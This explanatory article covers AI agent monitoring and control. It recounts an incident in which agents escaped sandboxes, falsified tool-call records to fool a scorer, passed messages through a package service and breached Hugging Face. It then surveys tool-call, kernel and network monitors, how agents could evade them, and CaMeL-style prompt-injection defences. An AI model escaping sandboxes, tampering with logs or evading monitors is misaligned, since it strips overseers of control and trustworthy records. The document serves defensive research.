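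The second explanation depends on the fact that any tool-call record can be false even if nobody has altered it. Suppose the shop's refund code runs on a server that the agent has taken over. The harness requests a refund of 45 euros, but the server pays out 450 and reports that it has paid 45. The harness records that answer exactly as received. The signatures that AEGIS adds to log entries would confirm that nobody had changed this one, but the shop would have to check its bank statement to find the real amount.

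A record is therefore good evidence only if the agent can neither change it later nor control the software that produces it.

The 96 transcripts are a minimum, because the search missed at least one known case and a skilful alteration would be harder to find. Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler or more extensive tampering and found none. They would have expected to see some cases of intermediate severity too if agents had succeeded at it. The steps that prepared the alterations were also visible in the transcripts. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering, nearly always to fool the automated scorer. Evidence of agents trying to avoid detection by people was rare and weak.

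The investigation had to rely on records that the agents might have changed. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the systems that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board in any important way, but they can't rule it out. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the team analysed them with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The model made several mistakes that the team did not notice for some time. They saw no sign that it had lied, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

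### What the replays show

After the incident, OpenAI tested whether the safeguards that had been off would have helped. In preliminary experiments, it ran its auto-review model on recorded sessions from the attack, and the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session. OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions it tested or how many harmless actions the model would have flagged. Auto-review also covers only calls that need extra permissions, so it might not have examined the ordinary package requests that carried the agents' messages.

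OpenAI also gave agents the system prompt and harness that customers use in Codex. In a new test based on ExploitGym, this reduced their tendency to attack systems outside the task by more than 99%. Even if that result holds up, a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once may still have some that attack outside systems.

The August report also claimed that OpenAI's current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI gave more detail in October. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors running, and the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach. Diario TI notes that nobody outside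 OpenAI has published a validation of this result.

It is unclear whether the 30-hour figure accounts for the agents' earlier activity. OpenAI's timeline shows agents reaching the internet just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first obtained data they should not have had from a Hugging Face server. An alert half an hour after they reached the internet would have come more than three days before the breach. OpenAI may be counting from a second escape, late on 9 July. If so, the published figure doesn't tell us whether the monitors would have caught the first one.

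This replay also shares two limits with OpenAI's earlier test of its trajectory monitor. The company had already studied the incident, and a replay of misbehaviour alone can't show how often the monitors raise false alarms. With tens of thousands of other agents in the evaluations, there might have been hundreds of false alarms, and staff might have taken much longer to reach the real one. Live agents that learned about the monitor might also have behaved differently from the recorded agents, which could not react to it.

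The biggest uncertainty is how staff would have responded to the alert. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes OpenAI as saying it believes staff would have had time to interrupt the activity. They probably would have, but the staff who received the alert on 27 June had two weeks before the breach and chose to let the run continue. A monitor that reads the agents' reasoning would have shown them what was happening much more clearly than a network scan did. Even so, the replay tests only the monitor, and the failure in June was in how staff responded to the alert.

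### OpenAI's changes and a second escape

One of OpenAI's changes reverses the default for that decision. In June, staff needed a reason to stop the run. OpenAI now expects them to pause an activity if they can't clear a severe alert within 30 minutes, though this rule works only where OpenAI has turned on paging. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

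OpenAI has also set out to monitor every workload in which a model has access to tools. According to the company's own figures, reported in The Tribune, this monitoring covered all internal Codex traffic and all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra by the end of October. It also covered most workloads for other models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

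The October system builds on the earlier trajectory monitor and on probes that select activity for closer review. Diario TI reports two features that address weaknesses the incident exposed. First, OpenAI sends a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag to the next stage. If the probes had missed all 1,200 agents and OpenAI had sampled whole sessions, about 60 would still have reached that stage. Second, for sensitive workloads, an automated investigator compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person. This could help OpenAI catch a false entry in the tool-call record, as long as the agent has not also falsified the other records.

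To produce such records, OpenAI is adding sensors to the machines that run the agents that can detect suspicious behaviour without relying on the agent's transcript. It has also put separate layers of network controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding computer cluster. These are meant to prevent an agent, or a service that an agent has taken over, from opening a new route to the internet. In July, the package service provided such a route because it could reach places that the agents could not.

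In September, a model in training found a way to reach the live internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The new monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened its safeguards. According to The Tribune, the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October.

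This is better evidence than the replay, because the monitors had to detect a live escape and the staff acted on the alert. It is still a single success that OpenAI chose to report, and escapes the monitors missed would not appear in such an account. The sandbox also failed again, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. A fast monitor can limit what an agent does after an escape, but 18 minutes may be too long if the agent can irreversibly leak data with one request.

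## Watching the operating system and the network

After the July incident, in which agents had altered some tool-call records, OpenAI began adding sensors to the machines that run its agents. These sensors observe what programs do, regardless of what the tool call contains. To open a file, start another program or contact another computer, a program has to send a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A monitor at this level also covers scripts that bundle many actions into one tool call. But a system call contains only details such as a file name or a network address. To judge it, the monitor has to work out which tool call it belongs to and what the user wanted.

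### One installation in three records

Suppose an employee asks the shop's agent to produce invoices as PDF files. The agent decides that it needs a software package, which I will call `invoice-kit`, and the harness records this tool call:

```
tool:     Bash
command:  pip install invoice-kit
result:   Successfully installed invoice-kit
```

Some packages contain code that the installer runs during installation, and `invoice-kit` is one of them. A sensor that logs system calls might record thousands of events, including these, in simplified form:

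```
start program   pip install invoice-kit
connect         package registry
write file      site-packages/invoice_kit/pdf.py
start program   python setup.py
read file       /srv/shop/.env
connect         203.0.113.20
```

A monitor on the network would record two destinations:

```
package registry      received 2,100 kB   sent 9 kB
stats.example.net     received 1 kB       sent 3 kB
```

The `.env` file contains the shop's settings, including its database password. The setup script may have read the file to find the shop's language and then reported an anonymous installation to the package's maker, or it may have sent the password. The connection was encrypted, so even the three records together don't show which happened, but they do give an investigator a specific script, file and destination to examine.

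| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The command and its place in the session, which a reviewer can compare with the user's request | The setup script, the files it read and the computers it contacted |
| System calls | The programs, files and connections on the machine, with the process responsible for each | The user's request, the content of encrypted messages, and events on other computers |
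| Network log | The destination, time and size of each transfer, even if the machine's own records are false | The process and the files behind a transfer |

The gap between the first two records can be large. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) ran agents in isolated virtual machines and logged their system calls and network traffic. In one run, an agent wrote a few lines of code to look up seven article titles. This was a single action in the trajectory, but the code connected to a bibliographic database 35 times.

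They also examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed the task's tests. In 16 of them, at least one run included activity unrelated to the task, such as contacting an irrelevant service or reading the files used for grading. Two people judged these cases, mainly from the system-level record, and went back to an agent's trajectory when they couldn't tell what it had been trying to do.

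### Three monitors of the declared call

Many monitors for agents inspect only the first of these records. Yuan and colleagues' AEGIS does so in three stages. It extracts all the text from a call's arguments, including text nested inside other arguments, and treats the call as suspicious if there is too much to unpack. It then searches the text for suspicious patterns from a list covering seven kinds of risk. Finally, it applies the operator's own policies.

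AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in the tests by Yuan and colleagues, but only two of these tried to send data out, compared with 11 aimed at databases, so the result is especially weak evidence that AEGIS prevents leaks. It delayed 99% of calls by no more than 23.1 milliseconds.

AEGIS would probably allow `pip install invoice-kit`, because the command doesn't resemble an attack. AEGIS lists `.env` as a sensitive file, so it would react if the agent asked to read that file directly, but the file's name never appears in this tool call.

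Prempti has the same limitation. Falco is an open-source security tool that normally applies rules to system calls, and its developers introduced Prempti in May 2026. Prempti applies rules in Falco's format to the tool calls that a coding agent declares, and can allow a call, deny it or ask the user. The default rules deny access to `.env` files and cloud credentials. Users can first run Prempti in a mode that only logs, then adjust the rules before turning on blocking.

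According to CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, Prempti does not monitor the system calls that a tool call produces. If an agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti receives both commands but no information about what the program does. CNCF recommends Falco's kernel sensors for monitoring what the program does. Prempti is easier to install because it needs neither administrator rights nor changes to the kernel.

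Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes a monitor that records tool calls but doesn't block them. Elastic, a search and security software company, had given hundreds of developers the coding agent Cursor and had no record of what the agent did on their laptops. Ordinary security software could not distinguish the agent's commands from the developer's because both ran under the same account. Elastic wrote a script of about 280 lines that Cursor runs at set points, such as before a shell command and after a file edit.

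In the two months after its rollout in May, the script logged over 13 million tool-call events from more than 1,100 machines, or roughly 200 per machine per day. One shell command can produce several events, so there were fewer calls than events. Agents read files about four times as often as they ran shell commands. Elastic also found more than 300 MCP servers in the log, 86% of which had only one or two users. It had previously relied on employees to mention the servers they used.

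Elastic's script approves each action before it writes the log entry, so a fault in the logging can't hold up a developer. If the logging fails, the action goes ahead unrecorded. The rollout also left gaps in coverage because Cursor loads the script's settings only when it starts. For a time, the deployment software reported success while many machines sent no events.

A developer with administrator rights can remove the script and, on a Mac, edit the log before it leaves the laptop. Elastic treats missing logs from an active machine as a warning sign. The log would contain the command that installed `invoice-kit`, but a search for agents that had read `.env` files would not find that command.

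### How AgentSight links a model's words to system calls

A monitor needs records of both the declared call and its effects to connect the two. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) built AgentSight to collect these records from outside the agent, without changing the agent or its harness. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility that lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel, which checks that they are safe to run. Such a program can then run whenever a particular event occurs, such as a process opening a file.

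The model's replies usually reach the agent over an encrypted connection. AgentSight attaches to the software library that encrypts and decrypts the messages, and copies the text before encryption or after decryption, so it doesn't need to break the encryption. This works only if the monitor has attached to the library the agent uses.

AgentSight then uses three kinds of evidence to link a reply to later events:

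- Process ancestry: the agent started the shell, the shell started `pip`, and `pip` started the setup script. AgentSight records each new process and its parent, so it can trace the script back to the agent.
- Timing: an event that follows a model's reply within 100 to 500 milliseconds probably has something to do with it.
- Matching arguments: if the reply contains `invoice-kit` and a new process has the same name among its arguments, the two probably belong together.

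A second language model checks the combined record for signs of trouble. In one case study, an agent had to build a program, and the program's documentation led the agent to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent read a system file and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task.

The other two case studies concerned wasted effort. One agent kept repeating a failed web search with the same mistake. In a team of six coding agents, some locked files that others needed, which delayed their work. These cases show what can be found in the combined record, but they don't give a false-negative or false-positive rate.

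AgentSight slowed three programming tasks by 0.4% to 4.9%, with an average of 2.9%. Zheng, Yu and their co-authors ran each task three times with AgentSight and three times without it, so the average is imprecise. The added time is still small compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model.

### Effects that appear hours later

Suppose the agent schedules a sales report for midnight. It writes a script, adds an entry to the system's schedule and finishes its session. At midnight, the operating system's scheduler starts the script. The scheduler is not a descendant of the agent, and hours have passed since the model's reply, so neither process ancestry nor timing connects the report to the agent.

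*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by labelling what the agent touches. Each new request to the model gets its own label, which the process handling the request carries. That process passes the label to any process it starts and any file it writes. When the scheduler opens the labelled script at midnight, it takes on the script's label, which can be traced to the original request.

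In two case studies, AgentLoupe traced a scheduled program to the session that created it, and a command in one session to an instruction that an earlier session had left in a project file. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would miss both links, but they leave a direct comparison to future work. On three ordinary tasks, AgentLoupe increased running time by 4.5% to 8.0%, and AgentSight by 1.7% to 4.5%.

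Labels can also spread too far. If an accounting program reads one labelled file and then writes 500 invoices, all 500 may carry the label, though the file affected only one. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a fresh label with every new request and storing a reference to the old one. Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often AgentLoupe creates false links or misses real ones.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) takes a narrower approach, following influence between processes and files without trying to infer what the model intended. It increased running times by 0.2% to 3.5%. When a child process ends, Agent-Warden marks its parent as influenced, even without evidence that any data passed between them. This preserves links through short-lived processes, but some of those links will be false.

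An investigator should therefore be able to see the evidence for each link. *ExecWeave* (2026) points out that people naturally read a line between a tool call and a process as proof that one caused the other. It attaches the supporting observations to each link and marks the links that are only inferred. Timing is particularly weak evidence when several agents share a project. *Soei* (2026) reports that timing alone could not establish which session had produced a version of a file or whether another session had used it.

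### Comparing the declaration with the effect

Once a monitor has linked a call to its effects, it can check whether the two match. In *EPISTEME* (2026), the agent declares each call's action type, such as a read-only experiment. The harness runs the call, records which files changed, and compares those changes with the declaration. In one example, the agent declared a text-processing command as read-only, but the command changed a test file.

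The text of a command may not reveal its effects, as with `cleanup.sh`, or may suggest an effect that never happens, as when the agent tries to delete a file that doesn't exist. *EPISTEME* keeps its journal outside the agent's workspace, so the model can't edit the observations. But the comparison comes after the call has run, so it can reveal damage but not prevent it. A check of changed files would also miss the setup script's use of `.env`, because reading a file doesn't change it.

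Some of AgentSight's developers later built a system that can intervene. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent or operator write rules that the kernel enforces on every program the agent starts. Rules can depend on earlier events. One might forbid the agent to commit code (record a finished set of changes) unless the tests have passed since the last edit. Another might forbid any process that has read `.env` to open an outside connection, which would stop the setup script whatever its reason for reading the file.

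The test of ActPlane used 38 rules from real software projects and 190 recorded sequences of agent work, of which 114 broke a rule and 76 complied. Some violations were visible in a tool call, while others happened inside a script or another file. A language model judged whether each system had brought the agent back into compliance or had wrongly hindered it.

| Monitor | Violations corrected (of 114) | Compliant sequences hindered (of 76) |
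|---|---|---|
| Language model that reads tool calls | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns in tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

Tool-call monitors did about as well as ActPlane when the violation was visible in the call, but they detected almost none of the most deeply hidden violations. ActPlane's advantage also depended on the explanation it gave the agent. Without the explanation, it detected nearly as many violations, but the agent usually failed to correct its behaviour.

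ActPlane still hindered 18 of the 76 compliant sequences, or 24%, mostly because a language model had translated a project's written rule too broadly. When it didn't explain its refusals, it hindered only one, perhaps because agents then changed their plans less. The compliant sequences included deliberate near-violations, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower.

ActPlane can refuse some system calls before they take effect, but its strongest response, ending the process, comes after the forbidden operation. With 32 rules, ActPlane slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9%. In the heaviest test, a build of the Linux kernel with 100 rules, the slowdown was up to 8.4%.

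### Data volume and false alarms

Recording events adds running time, and somebody also has to store and interpret them. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, collected 4,047 agent sessions, some of which contained attacks. They recorded only 15 kinds of kernel event, but the average session still produced about 3,500 events. The total was about 14 million, slightly more than Elastic's script logged from over 1,100 machines in two months.

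Most of these events are weak evidence of whether a session is harmful. Harmless sessions also started programs, searched folders and contacted other computers. The typical harmless session and the typical malicious one had similar event counts, and the differences appeared mainly among sessions with unusually high counts.

King and colleagues measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen malicious session a higher score than a harmless one. Falco's default rules scored 0.57, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The rules were written for servers, where an unexpected shell may signal a break-in, but coding agents routinely open shells.

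Bühler and colleagues got much better results from Falco with their own rules, which covered credentials, changes outside the workspace, programs from untrusted places, and connections to computers not on the task's list. In 50 runs, agents carried out 18 harmful actions that the researchers had planted, and the rules detected 14 of them. The rules raised no alarm in the other 32 runs, though the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 9%.

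All four misses were repeats of one case, in which a script changed a project setting in a way that would cause harm only later. The script made the change inside the workspace and contacted no other computer, so it broke none of the rules. The test covered only five planted attacks. An operator with many different tasks would also have to keep the lists of permitted computers up to date.

Tool calls and system calls also help detect different attacks. For silent leaks through log files, the detectors that King and colleagues tested averaged 0.59 with the prompts, tool descriptions and transcripts, and 0.98 with the kernel events. For attacks that planted misleading references in documents the agent retrieved, they averaged 0.91 with the first kind of evidence and 0.70 with the kernel events, because manipulated text leaves little trace in the kernel. With both kinds of evidence, they averaged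 at least 0.83 for each of the 12 kinds of attack.

These figures may favour kernel evidence somewhat, because King and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when their recordings showed its effect, which for many attacks was a particular pattern of system calls. AUROC also doesn't measure how many alarms a working monitor would raise.

A detector can also learn patterns specific to one harness instead of the signs of an attack. One detector scored 0.87 on unfamiliar kinds of attack, but only 0.66 when King and colleagues switched to a different agent and harness. It had relied on the number of temporary files, which the first harness created in every session but the second often didn't.

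### Why operators add a network gateway

A sensor on the host, the machine where the agent runs, can't follow a request to another company's computer. When the shop's harness sends a refund request to its payment provider, the sensor records an encrypted connection but not whether the refund is for 45 euros or 450. If the model's provider runs a tool on its own servers, the shop's machine makes no system calls for that tool's work. In both cases, the shop needs records from the other company.

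The host's records are also only as reliable as the host. King and colleagues ran their sensor in the same container as the agent and assumed that the agent would not interfere with it. Cui and colleagues assume that nobody has taken over the kernel. ActPlane loads its enforcement program and the operator's rules before the agent starts, and the agent can't change them, but this protection also fails if an attacker controls the kernel. The July incident, in which agents obtained credentials for security sensors, is a reason not to rely on such assumptions alone.

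Operators therefore send all the host's traffic through a gateway, which is a separate machine, and have the network block every other route. An agent that takes over the host may be able to falsify the records there, but it would also have to break into the gateway to change the gateway's log. The gateway can also refuse connections. If the shop permitted connections only to the package registry and its payment provider, the gateway would block the setup script's message to `stats.example.net`.

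A list of permitted destinations can stop some actions without judging the agent's purpose. Bühler and colleagues describe two cases that OpenAI disclosed from September 2026. In one, an agent uploaded data to a public text-sharing site to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. In the other, agents that were supposed to use only local files could not read each other's files, so they exchanged a spreadsheet through a public file-hosting service. The agents seem to have been trying to finish their tasks, and a gateway that did not permit those sites would have blocked both uploads.

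When traffic is encrypted, a gateway can normally record the destination's address and the amount of data, but not the content. An operator can have the gateway decrypt each message, check it and encrypt it again, but this only works with programs on the host that accept the gateway's certificate, and some refuse it. Decryption also means the gateway handles passwords and customer data in readable form, which makes a break-in there more serious.

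A list of allowed destinations would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from using the package service as a message board, because the agents were allowed to contact it. The shop could permit downloads from the registry and refuse uploads, but even a download request contains some text that the agent chooses.

The gateway's log doesn't identify the process behind a connection, so an investigator has to match the connection with the host's record by time, address and port. The comparison can also show that the host's sensor has failed or been tampered with, as when the gateway recorded 3 kB sent to `stats.example.net` but the host's log contains no such connection.

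## Limiting what an agent's program can do: CaMeL

Kernel sensors and network gateways observe what a program does after the agent writes it. Developers can also limit what the agent can write. No monitor can correctly classify every program in a general-purpose language, but a program in a small, restricted language is much easier to check.

CaMeL (short for CApabilities for MachinE Learning), which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), defends against prompt injection by limiting what an agent's program can do. A model turns the user's request into a short program. Special software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks each tool call against a policy.

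### Two models and an interpreter

An ordinary agent receives the user's request and the text of emails or web pages in one stream of tokens. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that there is no reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of that stream and ignore them in another. In 2023, he proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text instead.

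Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in this proposal. If the quarantined model has to find an email address, an injection can make it return the wrong one, and the privileged model will use that address without reading it. CaMeL therefore adds its own interpreter to run the program.

The privileged model, or planner, writes its plan in a restricted form of Python. Debenedetti and colleagues chose Python because models already write it well. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the planner cannot define its own functions. Open-ended loops are also excluded, according to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026).

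As the interpreter runs the plan, it attaches tags called capabilities to every value. The tags record where the value came from and who may read it, and a value computed from other values takes on their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the tool's name, its arguments and their tags to a policy, a short Python function that allows or denies the call.

### Sending Bob a document

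Suppose Ana asks her agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that his address and the document's title are in the meeting notes. The planner might write this program, shown in simplified form:

```
notes   = get_latest_notes()
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", notes, EmailAddress)
title   = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes, Text)
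doc     = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=doc)
```

The planner writes all five lines before anyone opens the notes. If Bob and Ana both have access to the notes and the document, the interpreter holds these tags when it reaches the last line:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | Meeting notes | Ana, Bob |
| `address` | Meeting notes, through the quarantined model | Ana, Bob |
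| `title` | Meeting notes, through the quarantined model | Ana, Bob |
| `doc` | Document store, with a title from the notes | Ana, Bob |

Suppose the policy for `send_email` allows a message if the recipient already has permission to read everything in it, and otherwise requires the user's approval. Bob has permission to read the document, so the email goes out.

Suppose an attacker has edited the notes. An added instruction to forward the payroll file has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the quarantined model can't call a tool. If the attacker has replaced Bob's address with their own, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. But the document's tag doesn't list the attacker as a reader, so the interpreter stops and asks Ana.

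The attacker can still do some harm. If the notes name a different document that Bob is allowed to read, the policy lets the agent send him the wrong one. The policy can also stop a legitimate email. If Bob asked for the document because he didn't have access to it, his name is missing from the tag and Ana has to approve the message.

The design does well on the four questions asked of other monitors. The plan can reach tools only through the interpreter, so every call is checked before it runs. The policy receives the actual arguments and their sources, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do. If the shop's reminder script ran this way, each reminder would reach the policy with an account number and a tag showing that the number came from the billing system. Whether the agent can alter the monitor depends on the tools. If one of the permitted tools were a shell, the plan might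 be able to reach the interpreter. Most systems that check agents' calls run the check in the agent's own process, according to *guardscope* (2026), a comparison of such controls.

### Results on AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, banking, the chat service Slack and travel booking. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 goals that an attacker might pursue through injected text. CaMeL solves 77% of the tasks, according to *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper about agents for industrial maintenance. Odersky and colleagues reproduce the results by suite for two models:

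| Suite | Tasks completed, o4-mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 81.4% | 53.8% | 0 of 1,148 |
| Banking | 62.5% | 52.8% | 1 of 288 |
| Slack | 68.6% | 48.6% | 0 of 210 |
| Travel | 74.3% | 1.4% | 0 of 280 |

The completion rates were probably measured under attack, because they correspond to whole numbers of attack trials. For example, the 1.4% is 2 of 140 travel trials. The same model completed 90 of 140 in Odersky and colleagues' own system, so the tasks were not too hard for it.

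These completion rates are a poor guide to how much work remains possible under strict policies. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, ran CaMeL on the 21 Slack tasks with four newer models, from Claude Opus 4.7 to Sonnet 5. They compared it with their own system, ELBA, in which an agent can read a result before it writes its next program. These are the totals without attacks:

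| | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 61 of 84 (73%) | 20 of 84 (24%) |
| ELBA | 64 of 84 (76%) | 37 of 84 (44%) |

The published Slack rates of 48.6% and 68.6% are closer to CaMeL's result with policies off than to its result with policies on. With policies off, CaMeL did almost as well as ELBA, although its planner worked without seeing any data, so most of the loss came from the policies. The two systems enforce different policies, so the 20 and the 37 are not strictly comparable. ELBA took about three times as long because it calls the model again whenever it needs to react to data.

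Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a similar drop on the banking suite. With policies on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs with each of the two models they tried, roughly half as many as with policies off. It also blocked every attack, whereas some succeeded with policies off.

Planning in advance lowers agents' success rate even without policies. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave five models 112 industrial tasks that several agents had to solve together. When each agent used CaMeL with no policies, the success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Better planners seem to cope better with writing code for data they haven't seen. Planning this way also requires more documentation, since the tool descriptions have to specify the exact form of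 each result.

### How much of the security comes from the policies

A low attack success rate doesn't show which part of the design stopped the other attacks. Garby and colleagues sorted the banking suite's 144 combinations of task and attack. In 97, the attack needs a tool that a plan for the user's task would never call. Writing the plan before the agent reads anything is almost enough to stop these attacks. The policies matter mainly for the other 47, where the plan already contains the kind of call the attacker needs.

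The division isn't perfect. One task requires the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. With policies off, CaMeL's planner sometimes wrote a loop that could call any tool named in the file, and two attacks succeeded. The program stayed within the restricted language, but it was in effect a small general-purpose agent, which only a check on the individual calls can limit.

Current models also resist most of AgentDojo's attacks without help. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, all four models withstood all 105 Slack attacks in both CaMeL and ELBA with the policies off. To test the policies, Zhou and colleagues altered ELBA so that any part of the agent that read an injected instruction received it as its task. Without policies, up to 42% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none succeeded in 735 trials per model, but the models completed only 40%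 to 48% of their tasks.

Data tracking can't stop a few attacks. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and an attacker replaces the bill. The request and the program are legitimate, and the payment details come from the file the user named. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's developers place this case outside their threat model. A policy could block all payments based on files, but then the agent couldn't pay real bills from files either.

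### Gaps in the tracking

A policy can rely on tags only if the interpreter tracks every way in which one value can influence another. Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. A program can reveal a secret by skipping a step, but CaMeL's interpreter updates tags only for the steps it runs. This is hard to fix because, as Schneider showed, a monitor can't detect this kind of leak from a single run. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves call a formal treatment of CaMeL a "crucial direction" for further work. As an alternative, Garby and colleagues propose a small programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof that its labels limit what untrusted or secret data can influence.

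CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent calls another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applications. The first agent retrieved the data and included the summary in its instruction to the agent that sends messages. That second agent treated the whole instruction as a trusted request from its user, so text planted in the applicant database reached its planner despite CaMeL. Anthropic had to deal with the same confusion in auto mode, where Claude can delegate to subagents.

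Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution is to send instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Data is sent as named values that keep their tags, and the second planner can use these values but not read them. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of trials without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected individually, and 0% with separate channels for instructions and data. None of these tests used policies.

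Untrusted data can also influence which of the planned steps the program takes. This is a particular problem for agents that control a desktop, because their plans have to allow for several possible pages. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to these agents and finds that a fake button can lead an agent down a dangerous branch of its own plan. The attacker can't add a step, but a long plan with many branches gives the attacker more steps to choose from.

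### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL's policies judge one call at a time, so a plan may fail at its last step after the earlier ones have already taken effect. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan. Their system, CaMeLoT, translates the program into a finite set of states, one for each point the program can reach, and marks which values come from untrusted sources. A standard verification tool then tests the result against rules such as this one:

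```
AG( call_send_money → ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted) )
```

AG means "at every point on every possible path". The rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. If a path breaks the rule, the tool returns that path, and the planner can revise the program before it makes any calls.

CaMeLoT can also check rules that, according to Schneider's theory, a monitor can't enforce by only watching a run, such as the rule that every refund owed is eventually paid. CaMeLoT examines the program before it runs, so it can reject a plan that opens an incident ticket but has a path on which nobody closes it. It can't guarantee that the ticketing system will work when the plan runs.

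The restricted language makes this possible. CaMeLoT treats each loop as one that may stop or continue after every round, rather than calculating how many times it will repeat. This keeps the number of states finite but sometimes leads CaMeLoT to reject a safe plan.

### If the planner can't be trusted

CaMeL's main guarantee is that untrusted data can't add steps to a plan. This is valuable if the original plan was sound. But if the planner itself pursues a harmful aim, it can include a harmful step from the start, and separating the two models gives no protection.

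The policies still apply, but a dishonest planner could get around some of them. In CaMeLoT, any value the planner writes directly into the program counts as trusted. The planner could write an address of its choice into the call to `send_email`, and a policy that checks only whether the address came from an untrusted source would allow it. The policy in Ana's example would still work, because it compares the recipient with the document's permitted readers, and the planner doesn't control that list. The shop's 100-euro limit on refunds would hold for the same reason. Policies are useful for AI control when they depend on information the planner can't control.

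Odersky and colleagues designed their system, TACIT, for an untrusted planner. The agent writes programs in a safe subset of the language Scala, and the compiler rejects any program that could pass secret data to a file, a network connection or the agent's context. The agent can request calculations on a secret document, or have a separate trusted model summarise it, but it never receives the text. The researchers ran 131 trials with each of two models, including trials with injected instructions and trials in which the user asked for the secrets outright. No secret reached the agent's output. Without the protection, the weaker model, MiniMax M2.5, revealed secrets in 8 of 11 trials in which the user asked for them.

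This protects against a bad planner more strongly than CaMeL does, but it covers only the flow of information and the use of permissions. An agent allowed to edit a report can still write a false one. Odersky and colleagues exclude wrong results and signals sent through timing from their guarantee.

### Who writes the policies

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection. Someone has to write and update the security policies, and users will tire of approving exceptions if there are too many. Willison otherwise welcomed the design, but he was nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about policies. He hoped for well-chosen defaults and a clear interface.

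End users have the most at stake, but so far their tools for controlling agents are the least reliable. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that developers can write rules that software enforces strictly, while end users mostly write instructions in ordinary language and depend on the model to follow them.

Several groups try to close this gap by translating written rules into code. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a language model to write policies in Cedar, an existing policy language. A separate checker rejects references to things that don't exist. In field tests, overly narrow policies made the agent so much less useful that developers switched off the protection. *NOMOS* (2026) also compiles written policies into fixed checks, which take microseconds per call. A comparable system used a language model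 to check each call that changed something, and it added 74% to the running time of simulated airline conversations.

A strictly enforced rule can still be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that deterministic rules may still be incomplete, and recommends testing them on scenarios written by other people. Zhou and colleagues point out that such systems have no false negatives, by which they mean that the systems miss nothing the policy forbids. If the shop forgot to restrict refunds to the account that paid, the interpreter would allow refunds to strangers.

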